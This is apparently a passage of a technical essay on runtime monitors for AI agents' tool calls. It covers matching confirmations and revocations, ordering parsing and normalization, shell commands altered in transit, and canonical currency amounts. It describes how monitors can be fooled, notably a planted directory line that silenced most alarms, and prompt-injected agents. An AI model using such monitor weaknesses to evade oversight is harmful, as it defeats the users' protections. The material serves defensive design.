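In the first trace, literal equality matches the confirmation but not the revocation, because "A" and "a" are different characters, so the message goes out. A monitor that folds case (converts all letters to lower case) matches the revocation and blocks the message. If the mail host ignores case, as most do, the user has revoked this same mailbox, and literal equality has produced a gap.

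In the second trace, a monitor that uses literal equality finds no confirmation for alee@corp.example and blocks the message. A monitor that removes dots matches the address to the confirmed a.lee@corp.example and lets the message through. On this host the two addresses are different mailboxes, so the message reaches someone the user never confirmed.

Literal equality fails on the first trace, and a comparison that ignores both case and dots fails on the second. Ignoring only case would give the right verdict on both, but only because it matches this host's rules. A monitor that checks messages to thousands of hosts will rarely have the rules for each one.

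The rule that each confirmation covers only one payment is also mixed, because it requires that no earlier payment has used the confirmation, which puts the earlier payment under a negation. *Trident* (2026), a monitor for agents' tool calls, has single-use permissions of this kind. A successful payment to a vendor uses up the permission to pay that vendor.

### A strict relation for confirmations and a loose one for revocations

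Nothing forces the two occurrences of M to be the same relation. The monitor can use a strict relation for confirmations and a loose one for revocations:

```
□ ∀x. ( send(x) → ( ¬∃z. ( revoked(z) ∧ loose(x, z) )
                    S  ∃y. ( confirmed(y) ∧ strict(x, y) ) ) )
```

As before, x ≈ y means that the rule's author intends x and y to count as the same value. Two conditions are needed:

1. If strict(x, y), then x ≈ y. The strict relation makes no false matches.
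2. If x ≈ y, then loose(x, y). The loose relation makes no false mismatches.

Under these conditions, the monitor lets no violation of the intended rule through. Suppose it allows a message to x. Then it has found a confirmed y with strict(x, y), so by the first condition the user confirmed x. It has also found no later revocation of any z with loose(x, z). If the user had later revoked x under another spelling z, then x ≈ z would hold, and by the second condition the monitor would have found that revocation.

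The general proof covers any rule written with these operators, provided the monitor uses the strict relation at every positive occurrence and the loose one at every negative occurrence. Suppose such a rule is true on a trace. Replacing the strict relation with ≈ loosens the comparison at positive occurrences only, so by (a) the rule stays true. Then replacing the loose relation with ≈ tightens the comparison at negative occurrences only, so by (b) the rule stays true. The result is the intended rule, so the trace complies with it.

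Neither relation has to be an equivalence relation, so the loose one can be a tolerance or an edit distance, which no canonicalizer can reproduce.

Literal equality meets the first condition only if the same text always refers to the same object, which was not true of "Alice" after her default account changed. The second condition is usually harder to meet. Nordwind GmbH and its web shop Polar Tools share a bank account, but comparing the spelling of their names cannot reveal this. For such pairs, the loose relation has to include an account lookup.

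The proof also assumes that the recorded events are genuine. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line containing the attacker's account, formatted like a normal directory entry, in data that their monitor read. In 94% of 403 banking runs that the monitor had flagged, it then accepted the attacker as a known payee and no longer raised an alarm. The monitor compared the payee correctly each time, but against a false record.

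Database researchers have used the same two-relation method for missing values. In *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, Guagliardo and Libkin start with a shop database in which every customer has paid for an order. A query asks for all customers without an order. If the order number in Mary's payment record is missing, SQL lists Mary, although she may well have ordered something. The comparison with the missing number is not true, which satisfies the query's "not exists" condition. A blocking rule that misses an unfamiliar spelling goes wrong in the same way.

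Guagliardo and Libkin rewrite a query so that equality stays strict where a match has to hold and is looser under a negation, where a missing value counts as a possible match. The rewritten query returns only answers that are correct whatever the missing values turn out to be. This remains true if the strict conditions are made stricter and the loose ones looser, so either can safely be approximated in that direction. In tests, every original query gave some wrong answers, even with only 0.5% of values missing. The rewritten queries gave none and kept all the correct answers that the original queries had found. Guagliardo and Libkin note that rewriting isn't guaranteed to keep every correct answer in general, and that some artificial queries lose all of theirs.

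Discourse seems to have arrived at a similar split for practical reasons. It checks the blocklist loosely whatever the administrator's settings, but by default it does not normalize addresses when checking whether an ordinary new user already has an account. Mastodon, the social network software, also matches loosely for blocks. According to its documentation on *canonical email blocks*, the server canonicalizes a blocked address and stores only a hash of it. This keeps the address itself out of the list, but it also prevents the server from comparing addresses by edit distance, because similar addresses do not have similar hashes.

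The choice between strict and loose matching depends on how many negations apply to the event, and the event's name can be misleading. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people restrict the use of their data and later lift the restriction. Arfelt and colleagues count a use as a violation if a restriction came earlier and the person has not lifted it since. The restriction needs loose matching because it forbids something, while lifting it needs strict matching because that permits something. With loose matching for the lifting, a user who unblocks Nordwind AG would also unblock Nordwind GmbH.

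### Which cases to put to the user

A monitor that is strict about confirmations and loose about revocations makes only one kind of error, which is to refuse too much. Exchanging the two relations gives a lenient version that makes only the opposite error. By the mirror image of the proof, whatever the lenient version refuses, the intended rule forbids as well. Running both versions gives three possible results:

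| Cautious version | Lenient version | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| allows | allows | allows the action |
| refuses | refuses | refuses the action |
| refuses | allows | asks the user |

The fourth combination can't occur, because the intended rule allows everything the cautious version allows, and the lenient version allows everything the intended rule allows.

For the two email traces, let the strict relation be literal equality, and let the loose one ignore both case and dots:

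| Trace | Cautious version | Lenient version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.lee confirmed, A.Lee revoked, message to a.lee | finds the revocation and refuses | misses the revocation and allows | ask |
| a.lee confirmed, message to alee | finds no confirmation and refuses | matches alee to a.lee and allows | ask |

Neither message goes out without the user's consent. In the first case, the monitor can prompt the user to confirm whether withdrawing A.Lee@corp.example was meant to cover a.lee@corp.example. In the second, it can show that the new address is missing a dot that the confirmed address has.

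The two versions can disagree only if the trace contains a pair that the loose relation accepts and the strict one rejects, because otherwise both relations give the same result for every comparison. These disputed pairs are the only ones the monitor can't settle with its two relations, so the user should decide whether the values are the same. However, not every disputed pair requires a question. If the user has also confirmed alee@corp.example, both versions allow the message despite the missing dot.

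*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), which deals with events that reach the monitor late, uses a similar third truth value for what is not yet known. Banks in the euro area also have a middle category. Before a transfer, the payee's bank compares the name with the account and reports a match, a close match, no match or that it could not check, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). For a close match, the payer sees the name registered for the account and can decide whether to go ahead.

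The question should go to the user rather than the agent, which may be acting on planted instructions. When *Trident*'s task policy doesn't cover a call, the call goes to the user, provided it passes a fixed root policy. *Trident* doesn't ask the language model that wrote the task policy to add a rule, because the agent's planner could then control the policy.

### What the extra questions cost

If an agent sends 1,000 messages a day and the two versions disagree on 20 of them, the user gets 20 extra questions a day. Refusing all 20 messages would keep the proof intact but block some of them needlessly. If the user decides instead, the protection depends on the user's attention.

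Users can pay little attention to confirmation prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of this programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw one prompt per session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If users did no better with disputed addresses, about 86% of messages to a wrong recipient would still go out after the user was asked to confirm.

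Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had no real project at stake. Two addresses shown side by side are probably also easier to judge than a shell command. Users seem to read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. But the decline over a session suggests that each unnecessary question makes the next one less effective.

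The wording of the confirmation prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt that reads only "Send to alee@corp.example?" is also uninformative, because it omits the reason confirmation is needed.

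The best way to ask fewer questions is to bring the two relations closer to intended sameness. If the developer knows that corp.example ignores case but distinguishes dots, both relations can fold case and keep dots for that host. The monitor then refuses both messages in the example without asking. Each such fact removes a group of disputed pairs.

The monitor should also record each answer as a new event. If the user approves alee@corp.example, the event confirmed(alee@corp.example) matches the next message literally, so the user doesn't have to answer again. If the user says the withdrawal of A.Lee was meant to cover a.lee, the event revoked(a.lee@corp.example) also settles later messages by a literal match.

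It would be risky to generalize from these answers, for example by concluding after ten approvals that dots never matter on a host. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. So ten quick approvals are weak evidence that each pair of addresses belonged to one person.

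## Parsing, normalizing and recording arguments before the rule reads them

Strict and loose matching both need two values to compare, but an agent writes text, and software has to extract the values from it first. Suppose the user has confirmed a payment of 1500 euros to Nordwind GmbH, dated 15 December. On 7 December the agent writes this call:

```
{"name": "pay", "arguments": {"payee": " Nordwind GmbH", "amount": "1.500,00 €"}}
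```

The payee starts with a stray space, the amount is text, and the date is missing. A monitor can still reach the right verdict if the work happens in this order:

| Step | What the software does | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | turns the text into an object, once | two fields, payee and amount |
| 2. Check the schema | refuses unknown fields, missing required fields and wrong types | both fields are allowed, and the date is optional |
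| 3. Fill in defaults | adds the values the tool would assume | date: "today" |
| 4. Normalize | applies the canonicalizer for each field's declared type | "Nordwind GmbH", 1500 EUR, 7 December |
| 5. Resolve names | looks up what each name refers to | account ending in 2210 |
| 6. Record | writes the proposed call to the trace | a pay event marked "proposed" |
| 7. Evaluate the rule | looks for a matching confirmation | none for 7 December, so the monitor refuses |
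| 8. Execute | passes the checked object to the tool | not reached |

The user's confirmation should go through the same code up to step 6. Otherwise one value may contain a space that was removed from the other.

A schema lists the fields a tool accepts and their types. A closed schema allows no other fields. With an open schema, the monitor may ignore an extra field that the tool acts on, such as a second payee. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through tool calls, describes a monitor that rejects unknown tools and fields outside the schema, and forwards only the argument object it has checked.

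Forwarding the object also means the tool doesn't have to parse the text again. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) report that most pairs of JSON parsers and validators they tested disagree on some inputs. They recommend parsing each call once and forwarding the parsed call.

The declared type in step 4 has to be more specific than "string", because names, paths and passwords are all strings but need different treatment. A program that infers the type from the content will sometimes get it wrong, since "1.500" could be an amount or a version number.

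### What goes wrong when steps change places

The best-known mistake is to check a value before normalizing it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates it with a program that accepts a path only if it begins with "/safe_dir/". The input "/safe_dir/../" passes. The program then computes the canonical path, resolving ".." to the parent directory, and gets "/", the root of the file system. The fix is to compute the canonical path first and test that.

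A blocking rule that checks arguments before they are normalized can let a blocked payment through. If the user has blocked "Polar Tools" and the agent pays "POLAR TOOLS", a check on the raw text finds no block, and normalization then passes the blocked name to the tool. In a confirmation rule that uses literal equality, checking early usually causes a needless block. The rule in the path example also grants permission, but it lets the attacker in because it tests only the beginning of the text.

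Step 2 comes before normalization, but it checks only which fields are present and their JSON types. Any test of what a value means, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted folders, belongs in step 7. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second pass can produce dangerous characters after the check. Spotify had this problem with its usernames.

Other swaps do damage too:

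- **Defaults after the rule.** The monitor finds no date in the call. If its author told it to skip missing fields, it matches the confirmation for 15 December, and the bank pays on the 7th.
- **Defaults before the schema check.** A default can fill a required field that the agent forgot, so nobody learns that it was missing.
- **Resolving before normalizing.** The address book has no entry for " Nordwind GmbH" with a leading space, so the lookup fails or, worse, returns the nearest name.
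- **Recording only after execution.** If the program crashes just after the payment, the trace contains no payment, and a rule that allows one payment per confirmation permits another.

If the monitor records a call before the rule reads it, the trace has to distinguish proposed, refused and executed calls so that a refused call doesn't use up a confirmation. The monitor could also approve two calls on the same confirmation if they arrive at the same time. *ToolFence* (2026), an authorization system for agents, therefore checks the call and reserves one permitted use in a single indivisible step before sending the call to the tool.

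Fatmi tested a similar lock in Faramesh with 1,000,000 copies of one request spread over 64 parallel workers, and the request never ran twice. Faramesh recognizes copies by their canonical form, so a false match can suppress an action. For example, it ignores a trailing space in an email body, so an email that reads "ok" plus a space would by default count as a repeat of one without the space and would not be sent.

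A proof about the rule doesn't cover the earlier steps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that every call its monitor allows satisfies the written policy. A trusted adapter gives the monitor the relevant facts, which it derives from the tool call and the state of the environment. The guarantee holds in the real world only if those facts are accurate and every call with consequences passes through the monitor. If the adapter reads "1.500,00 €" as 1.5, the proof is still correct, but the monitor may allow the wrong payment.

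### Calls that change on the way to the program

The program may also receive different text from what the agent wrote. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to shell commands, which tell an operating system what to run. A command passes through five hops: the tool interface packages it, a wrapper hands it to the shell, the shell parses it, the operating system passes the arguments on, and the target program parses them again. Each hop can alter the command. For instance, a hop that strips quotation marks turns `console.log("test")` into `console.log(test)`, where `test` refers to a variable instead of a word.

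Running recorded commands again would be dangerous, so Yang and colleagues replaced the program at each hop with a "witness", a small program that reports what it received and executes nothing. They replayed commands from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on Windows. The sessions contained 47,828 shell calls. They concentrated on "exposed" calls, which had features that a hop might alter. In Bash, these were calls with an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters.

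Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls (12.0%). Across both agents and shells, changed calls make up about 2.5% of all recorded calls. The tool merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that ran, and 535 of those (80.7%) performed the wrong action without an error message. On Linux, the same tool delivered every command as written.

A rule can therefore hold on the trace even though what actually runs violates it. For example, the user confirms a command, the agent sends exactly that command, and the monitor finds a literal match, but the shell runs something else.

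Comparing the text sent with the text received raises false alarms. Two people labelled pairs of sent and received commands by whether both had the same effect, and they agreed on 115 pairs. Literal comparison wrongly marked 15 of the 35 pairs with the same effect as changed, but made no other errors. Yang and colleagues used a different method, which classified all 115 pairs correctly.

Their method parses both texts with the receiver's own parser and compares the results. This works better because the same difference in text can change an argument in one context and not in another, depending on the receiver's rules. For example, Bash reads `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` as the same three characters, so treating them as equal does no harm. Within single quotes, Bash keeps every character, so `'a\\b'` and `'a\b'` are different arguments.

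The receiver's parser is the right one to use for comparing calls, because two calls count as the same if the tool would do the same thing with them, and what the tool does starts from what its parser returns. Any other parser will give wrong results wherever it differs from the receiver's. The comparison can show that two commands both delete `notes.txt`, but not that `notes.txt` is still the file the user had in mind.

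Yang and colleagues also built a repair, INTACT. It can, for example, put the command in a file for the shell to read, because adding more quotation marks only moves the problem to the next hop. If no safe route exists, INTACT refuses the call. In the developers' later sessions, it rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed. With a repair like this, the permission rules must still check the original command, because otherwise the monitor would receive only an instruction to read a file.

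Structured arguments reduce the risk but don't remove it. Yang and colleagues sent 20 awkward test values through 22 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Ten of the servers changed at least one value. A log that contains only the agent's call doesn't show such changes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* keeps four records: the arguments the model generated, those the monitor let through, those the tool executed and those the recipient got.

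### Normalizing the log or normalizing inside the rule

Normalization can happen before the monitor starts, so that the log contains only canonical values, or inside the rule, through a function c that the rule applies to both sides:

```
□ ∀p. ( pay(p) → ♦ ∃q. ( confirmed(q) ∧ c(q) = c(p) ) )
```

Kekatos and colleagues normalized the log with a program that turned recorded runs into typed events, which MonPoly read without modification. This made it easy to swap in other monitors. On one collection of 483 attacks, MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon (which has a formally verified core) all flagged the same 347. But because all three depended on the same normalization, their agreement is not evidence that the normalization was correct.

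Kekatos and colleagues found two mistakes in the program. It recognized approvals by searching tool names for certain pieces of text, one of which, "ack", also occurred in the names of unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. It also classified some calls that only read data as approvals or as financial actions. A false approval silences an alarm, and a false financial action raises one. After the correction, the share of successful attacks detected on the benchmark AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and alarms on harmless runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

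Event names therefore need as much care as argument values. When Kekatos and colleagues checked the corrected program against 54 tool names they had classified by hand, it classified 47 exactly right.

Calling the function inside the rule lets reviewers see how values are compared, and it allows strict matching at one occurrence and loose matching at another. It also makes some mistakes easier. If an author writes c(q) = p, only the confirmed value is normalized, so when c converts text to lower case, a confirmed "Nordwind GmbH" will not match an identical executed value. If c consults an address book, the rule can give different verdicts on the same log after the address book changes. The monitor also has to support such functions, and to find matches quickly in a hash table, it needs to store c(q) when the confirmation arrives.

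For most agents, normalizing the log is the better default, with one column for strict matching and another for loose matching. The rule then only has to test for equality, unless the comparison uses a tolerance or an edit distance, which still has to go into the rule.

### Raw values, canonical values or both

A log of raw values preserves the evidence, but checking an old verdict then requires rerunning the canonicalizer exactly as it was. A log of canonical values makes that check simple. Fatmi's Faramesh takes this approach, using only the canonical form for both its decisions and its decision log, so an auditor can apply a new policy to old actions without running the agent again. The drawback is that the canonicalizer's errors leave no trace in the log. If it has merged Nordwind AG with Nordwind GmbH, the log shows what look like two ordinary payments to the same company.

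Keeping both costs a little storage and allows both checks. An event for the payment could look like this:

```
{"event": "pay", "status": "proposed", "normalizer": "v12",
 "payee": {"raw": " Nordwind GmbH", "strict": "Nordwind GmbH",
           "loose": "nordwind", "account": "2210",
           "source": "vendor_records"}}
```

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number and the time. The scheme doesn't have separate fields for the raw and canonical recipient, so a developer who adopts it should add a field so that both are recorded.

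Confirmations are the hardest events to record. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service whose rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change, always in reply to a message from the agent. None of the 26 tools recorded an approval. If the user approves a payment by writing only "yes, go ahead", the payee and the amount are in the agent's message. The software has to take the confirmed values from the message the user saw, and it should store that message with the answer.

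AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals because each run has a single user message at the start. Even a well-designed approval field would stay empty in them.

### When to look up what a name refers to

Step 5 replaces a name with the object it refers to, and the answer can change during a run, as it did when Alice's default account changed from 4417 to 0932. The software can look up the name at several moments:

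| When the software looks up "Alice" | What this guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only at confirmation, keeping the account number for the payment | The money goes to the account that the window showed | Alice may have stopped using that account |
| Only at the check | The monitor judges the account that "Alice" means at that moment | The user may have approved another account, and the default may change again before the payment |
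| Only at execution, inside the tool | The money goes to Alice's current default account | The monitor has compared names, so its verdict doesn't cover the account |
| At confirmation and again at the check | The monitor detects that the two accounts differ | The default may change between the check and the payment |

For a payment, looking up the account at both moments is safest, provided that the software then gives the tool the account number instead of the name. The tool then doesn't need to look anything up, which closes the last opening in the table. *ToolFence* reserves a permitted use in one indivisible step, which prevents a second use of the same permission but would not close this opening, because Alice could still change her default account.

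Sometimes the user wants a value looked up when the call runs. Someone who confirms "page the engineer on call if the server fails" means whoever is on call when it fails. The confirmed value is then the role, and the trace should record both the role and the person who received the message.

If the user blocked Alice while her name referred to account 4417, a monitor that stores only the account number will allow a payment to her new account, and one that stores only the name will allow a payment to 4417 once that account has a different label. A cautious monitor therefore stores both and refuses a payment if either matches. Confirmations need a stricter match, so it permits a confirmed payment only if the name referred to the same account at confirmation and at the time of the call.

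The lookup must also come from a source that an attacker can't write to. After a planted directory line silenced alarms in their monitor, Kekatos and colleagues changed the condition so that a payee counted as known only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then silenced no alarms, and detection and the number of false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the directory tool would still succeed.

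*Trident* applies the same idea to each value that fills a gap in its policy. In one example, where an agent has to pay a caterer, the monitor takes the account number from the company's vendor records and notes the tool, record and field it came from. A different account number in an email can't fill that gap, even if the email looks genuine.

All these lookups should finish before step 7. Fatmi advises against any network access while the monitor evaluates the policy. External facts, such as an approval, go into the recorded state first, so the same record always leads to the same decision.

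### What three normalization layers leave uninterpreted

Faramesh, AIRGuard and CARE each put a normalization layer in front of an agent's tools, but their outputs differ. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks whether the user's task authorizes the agent's action. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screens individual shell commands for danger.

| | Faramesh | AIRGuard | CARE |
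|---|---|---|---|
| Result of normalizing | actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact, context | type of action, target, expected effect, the resource that prompted it | a simplified command, kept beside the original |
| What it does not interpret | the agent's reasons, and requests that are too vague | the agent's stated intention, and effects hidden inside a tool | anything it could learn only by running the command, and earlier commands |
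| In case of doubt | denies or defers | asks the user, inspects, isolates or blocks | refuses, or passes a borderline command to a language model |

Faramesh comes closest to what a confirmation rule needs, because its canonical form includes the parameters. It fills in defaults, sorts the fields and replaces words with terms from a fixed vocabulary. In one of Fatmi's examples, a call to "deploy" the payments service and a call to "release" it get the same form. Many software teams deploy new code to a server first and release it to customers later, so for them this vocabulary entry would cause a false match.

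The same example includes the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production." Turning a sentence into fields requires interpreting its meaning, which Fatmi elsewhere places outside the system's scope. A developer should accept only structured calls at this point.

AIRGuard's form is too coarse to link a payment to its confirmation. It contains the target but has no field for exact arguments such as the amount, and the expected effect is an estimate. AIRGuard is still useful because it doesn't treat text that the agent has read as permission. A recipient suggested on a web page can inform the agent but doesn't authorize an email. In tests by Qin and colleagues with the model GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded in 22% of cases without a defence, 17% with the policy only in the model's instructions, and 4% with the guard enforcing it. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from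 86% to 75% with the guard. AIRGuard can't check what a tool does internally, so it has to intercept calls to every tool that matters.

CARE handles shell commands, which are the hardest input because the same deletion can appear as a plain command, inside a call to another shell, or in pieces that the shell joins just before execution. CARE undoes a fixed set of these disguises in a single pass, without running anything. It also follows links between files when it checks a path, but Liu and colleagues say it doesn't replace protection against changes between the check and the execution.

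CARE parses commands with a Python library called bashlex, not with Bash itself. By the standard of Yang and colleagues, this is the wrong parser to use. In one test of 65 dangerous commands, bashlex could not parse 11%. When CARE can't parse a command, it refuses it if the text contains a high-risk word and otherwise passes it to the remaining checks. That may be reasonable for a filter that looks for danger, but in a confirmation rule the monitor should refuse every command it can't parse, because it has no canonical form to compare.

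It is often better to give the agent separate tools for specific operations than a general shell. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, includes an example policy that forbids uploading any file copied from `data/servers.csv` and not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the policy can read the file names directly from the arguments. But with a shell tool, each event is one long command string, so the policy can only approximate this restriction.

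## Amounts and currencies

A separate payment tool gives the monitor an amount field to read, but software can write the same sum into that field in many ways. If the user confirms €1,500, the payment call may contain the number 1500, the text "1.500,00 €" or the number 150000, the sum in cents. To compare the confirmed and executed amounts, the monitor needs the notation, currency and unit of each.

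### One number in several spellings

The simplest mismatch is between a number and the same number written as text. In Cedar, a policy language for access decisions, `5 == "5"` is false.

Converting the text to a number fixes this, but many programming languages use binary floating point by default, which builds fractions from halves, quarters, eighths and so on. No such sum equals 19.99 exactly, so the computer stores a number slightly below it. Multiplying that by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction gets 1998 cents. If the monitor rounds but the payment tool drops the fraction, the monitor finds the confirmation for 1999 cents and allows a payment that is one cent short. Using a decimal type or reading the digits straight into an integer avoids the problem. Babel, a Python library for number formats, switched its decimal parser from binary floats to decimals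 in an early release.

Trailing zeros matter only in a text comparison. The payment platform IXOPAY accepts both 15.75 and 15.750 for US dollars, so a monitor that compares text could refuse a payment that the platform would accept.

Decimal and thousands separators cause more expensive errors. Mozilla's browser tests format the same number as "123,456.78" in British English, "123.456,78" in German and "123 456,78" in French. A parser set to the wrong notation often returns a wrong number instead of an error. Localize, a library for the Elixir programming language, has a lenient mode that parses "1.23" as 123 in German, because it treats the point as a thousands separator. An agent that copies €1.23 from an English receipt into a German form that parses numbers this way could pay a hundred times too much.

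Many parsers are lenient because their designers wanted to help people fill in forms. Unicode's rules for reading numbers suggest ignoring most characters that have no role in the number, and using the first sign or currency symbol if there are several. In a permission check, ignoring a character can turn one amount into another. Developers can't always switch the leniency off. The ICU project, which maintains a widely used library for international text, describes the lenient handling of separators in its Java version as undocumented and uncontrollable.

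A currency symbol doesn't always identify the currency. Localize's amount parser rejects "$2.00" in French because several dollar currencies share the sign, but another function in the same library interprets the sign as the Canadian dollar. If the confirmation window used one function and the monitor used the other, they would handle the same text differently.

### Whole units and minor units

Payment interfaces also differ in the units they use for amounts. Stripe's *Supported currencies* requires every amount to be in the currency's minor unit, so 10 US dollars is written as 1000. IXOPAY uses major units, such as 15.75. Adyen's *Currency codes* specifies minor units everywhere except in the interface for card terminals.

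The factor between the two units depends on the currency. ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes, gives the euro two decimal digits, the Japanese yen none and the Kuwaiti dinar three. But payment services depart from the standard for some currencies, and they don't all choose the same ones. This is how much money the integer 500 stands for at Stripe and at Adyen:

| Currency | Decimals in ISO 4217 | 500 at Stripe | 500 at Adyen |
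|---|---|---|---|
| Euro (EUR) | 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Japanese yen (JPY) | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Chilean peso (CLP) | 0 | 500 | 5 |
| Icelandic króna (ISK) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ugandan shilling (UGX) | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Indonesian rupiah (IDR) | 2 | 5.00 | 500 |

A third service, which Datatrans' *Currency Codes and Minor Units* documents, gives the króna no decimals, so 500 there means 500 krónur.

The króna's history explains part of the disagreement. Its subunit, worth a hundredth of a króna, stopped being legal tender in 2003, and *ISO 4217 Amendment Number 137* (ISO 4217 Maintenance Agency, 2007) removed the króna's decimals from the standard. Card networks did not follow until April 2023, according to *Iceland to remove minor currency units from April 2023* (Ruggles, 2023). Stripe still expects two decimal digits for compatibility with older software, and both must be zeros. The Ugandan shilling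 is also easy to get wrong, because Stripe's page lists it among the currencies without decimals. Developers must send 5 shillings as 500, but this requirement appears only in a later note on special cases.

Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, had this kind of error with a donation of 10,400 Chilean pesos, about $10.50. Its software treated the peso as a currency without decimals, as ISO 4217 does, and sent the integer 10400 to Adyen. Adyen counts the peso with two decimals, so it charged 104.00 pesos. Wikimedia's developers fixed the error by adding exceptions for Adyen to the code that converts amounts.

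A monitor would have caught this error only if it converted the amount independently of the payment software. If it used the same conversion code, it would have read the 10400 in the call as 10,400 pesos, matched that to the amount the donor confirmed and allowed the charge. It would have refused the charge if it used Adyen's table, which makes the amount 104 pesos.

### What "1.500" can mean

The number represented by the text "1.500" depends on the notation, currency and unit. In German notation the point separates thousands, so for euros the text means 1,500 euros, or 150,000 cents. In English notation it means 1.5 euros, or 150 cents. In English notation for Kuwaiti dinars, it means 1.5 dinars, or 1,500 fils, because a dinar has 1,000 fils.

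A canonical form that drops some of this information makes false matches:

| What the canonical form keeps | Euros, German notation | Euros, English notation | Dinars, English notation | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | all three sums with each other |
| Text and currency | EUR 1.500 | EUR 1.500 | KWD 1.500 | €1,500 with €1.50 |
| Number of major units | 1500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | €1.50 with 1.5 dinars |
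| Number of minor units | 150000 | 150 | 1500 | 1.5 dinars with €15.00 |
| Currency and number of minor units | EUR 150000 | EUR 150 | KWD 1500 | none |

Dropping the notation is the most dangerous of these mistakes for a company that works in one currency. If the user confirms "1.500" euros on an English page, the amount is €1.50, but when the agent enters the same text in a German form, it pays €1,500. The monitor detects no mismatch because the text and currency are the same.

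Comparing the number of minor units without the currency is a harder mistake to notice, because it distinguishes these three sums, and a developer who tests only these would find no error. But 1,500 is also the number of cents in €15.00 and of yen in ¥1,500, so a confirmation for any of these sums would permit the others.

The parser has to use the notation of the place where the text originated. If an agent working for a German user copies "1.500" from an English invoice, the user's language setting gives the wrong reading. Localize catches some of these cases. It rejects an amount with one to three digits, a decimal mark and three more digits if the currency has fewer than three decimals, because the last three digits may be a thousands group. Its English parser therefore rejects "€1.500" but accepts "KWD 1.500". Its German parser reads "1.500 €" as 1,500 euros, so it misses the error if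 someone has labelled the English invoice as German.

### The form to compare and the inputs to refuse

Rules should compare amounts in the form shown in the last row of the table, which pairs the ISO 4217 currency code with an integer count of minor units, such as ("EUR", 150000). The number of decimals should come from ISO 4217 for every currency, and each payment interface should have a small converter to this form. For Chilean pesos at Adyen, the converter divides by 100 and refuses the call if there is a remainder. Each converter should also change the currency code to upper case, since Stripe requires lower case ("eur") and Adyen's documentation lists the codes in upper case.

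The version number stored with each canonical form must also cover the ISO 4217 table. The ISO 4217 Maintenance Agency's *ISO 4217 Amendment Number 155* (2013) set the Ugandan shilling to zero decimals and noted that a much earlier amendment had already required it.

Converting every amount to one currency would simplify the canonical form, but it would make some different sums equal, even at a fixed rate. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026, at 1.95583 leva to the euro according to SIX's *Your Source for Financial Data Standards*. At that rate, 999.99 leva and 1,000.00 leva both round to €511.29. If the user confirmed a sum in leva before the change, the agent should ask for a new confirmation in euros.

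The converter should refuse these inputs instead of guessing:

- An amount without a currency, or with a symbol that several possible currencies share.
- A separator that could mark either thousands or decimals, as in "1,599 €" on a German page.
- More decimals than the currency has, unless the extra digits are zeros. €10.50 and €10.500 are the same sum, but €10.505 can't be paid. PayPal's *Card currency brand table demo* similarly warns of an error if a program sends a decimal amount in a currency without decimals.
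- A negative amount in a payment. Accountants write negative sums in parentheses, and Localize reads "(1 234,56 €)" as minus 1,234.56 euros.
- More than one amount or currency in a call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a call with an amount of 10000 and a total of −10000, which add up to zero in a careless check. Their approval gateway allows one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together.

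A refusal is usually easy to recover from because the agent can write the amount again. A tool schema that requires an integer and a currency code prevents most of these cases, but the agent then has to convert the amount, for example from euros to cents. If it forgets, it writes 1500 for €1,500, which is a valid value but means €15.00. The rule catches the mistake if the recorded confirmation holds the €1,500 that the user saw.

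The confirmation window should show the amount from the canonical form, written in the user's own notation, so that a user who expects to pay €1.50 has a chance to notice "€1,500.00". Unicode's rules likewise recommend displaying the parsed number before using it when the input is ambiguous.

The formatting code must not round. An example in Babel's *Numbers and Currencies* formats 1,099.98 Colombian pesos for a Spanish reader as "1.100", because Babel's data gives the peso no decimals, although ISO 4217 gives it two. The user would then approve 1,100 pesos while the log recorded 1,099.98.

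### Typed decimals in policy languages

Some policy languages have a decimal type that solves part of the problem. Cedar's `decimal()` turns text into a number with at most four digits after the point, which is enough for every currency in ISO 4217. Cedar's Go implementation stores the value as an integer multiplied by 10,000. Both "1.5" and "1.50" become 15000, so trailing zeros and binary rounding can't cause a mismatch.

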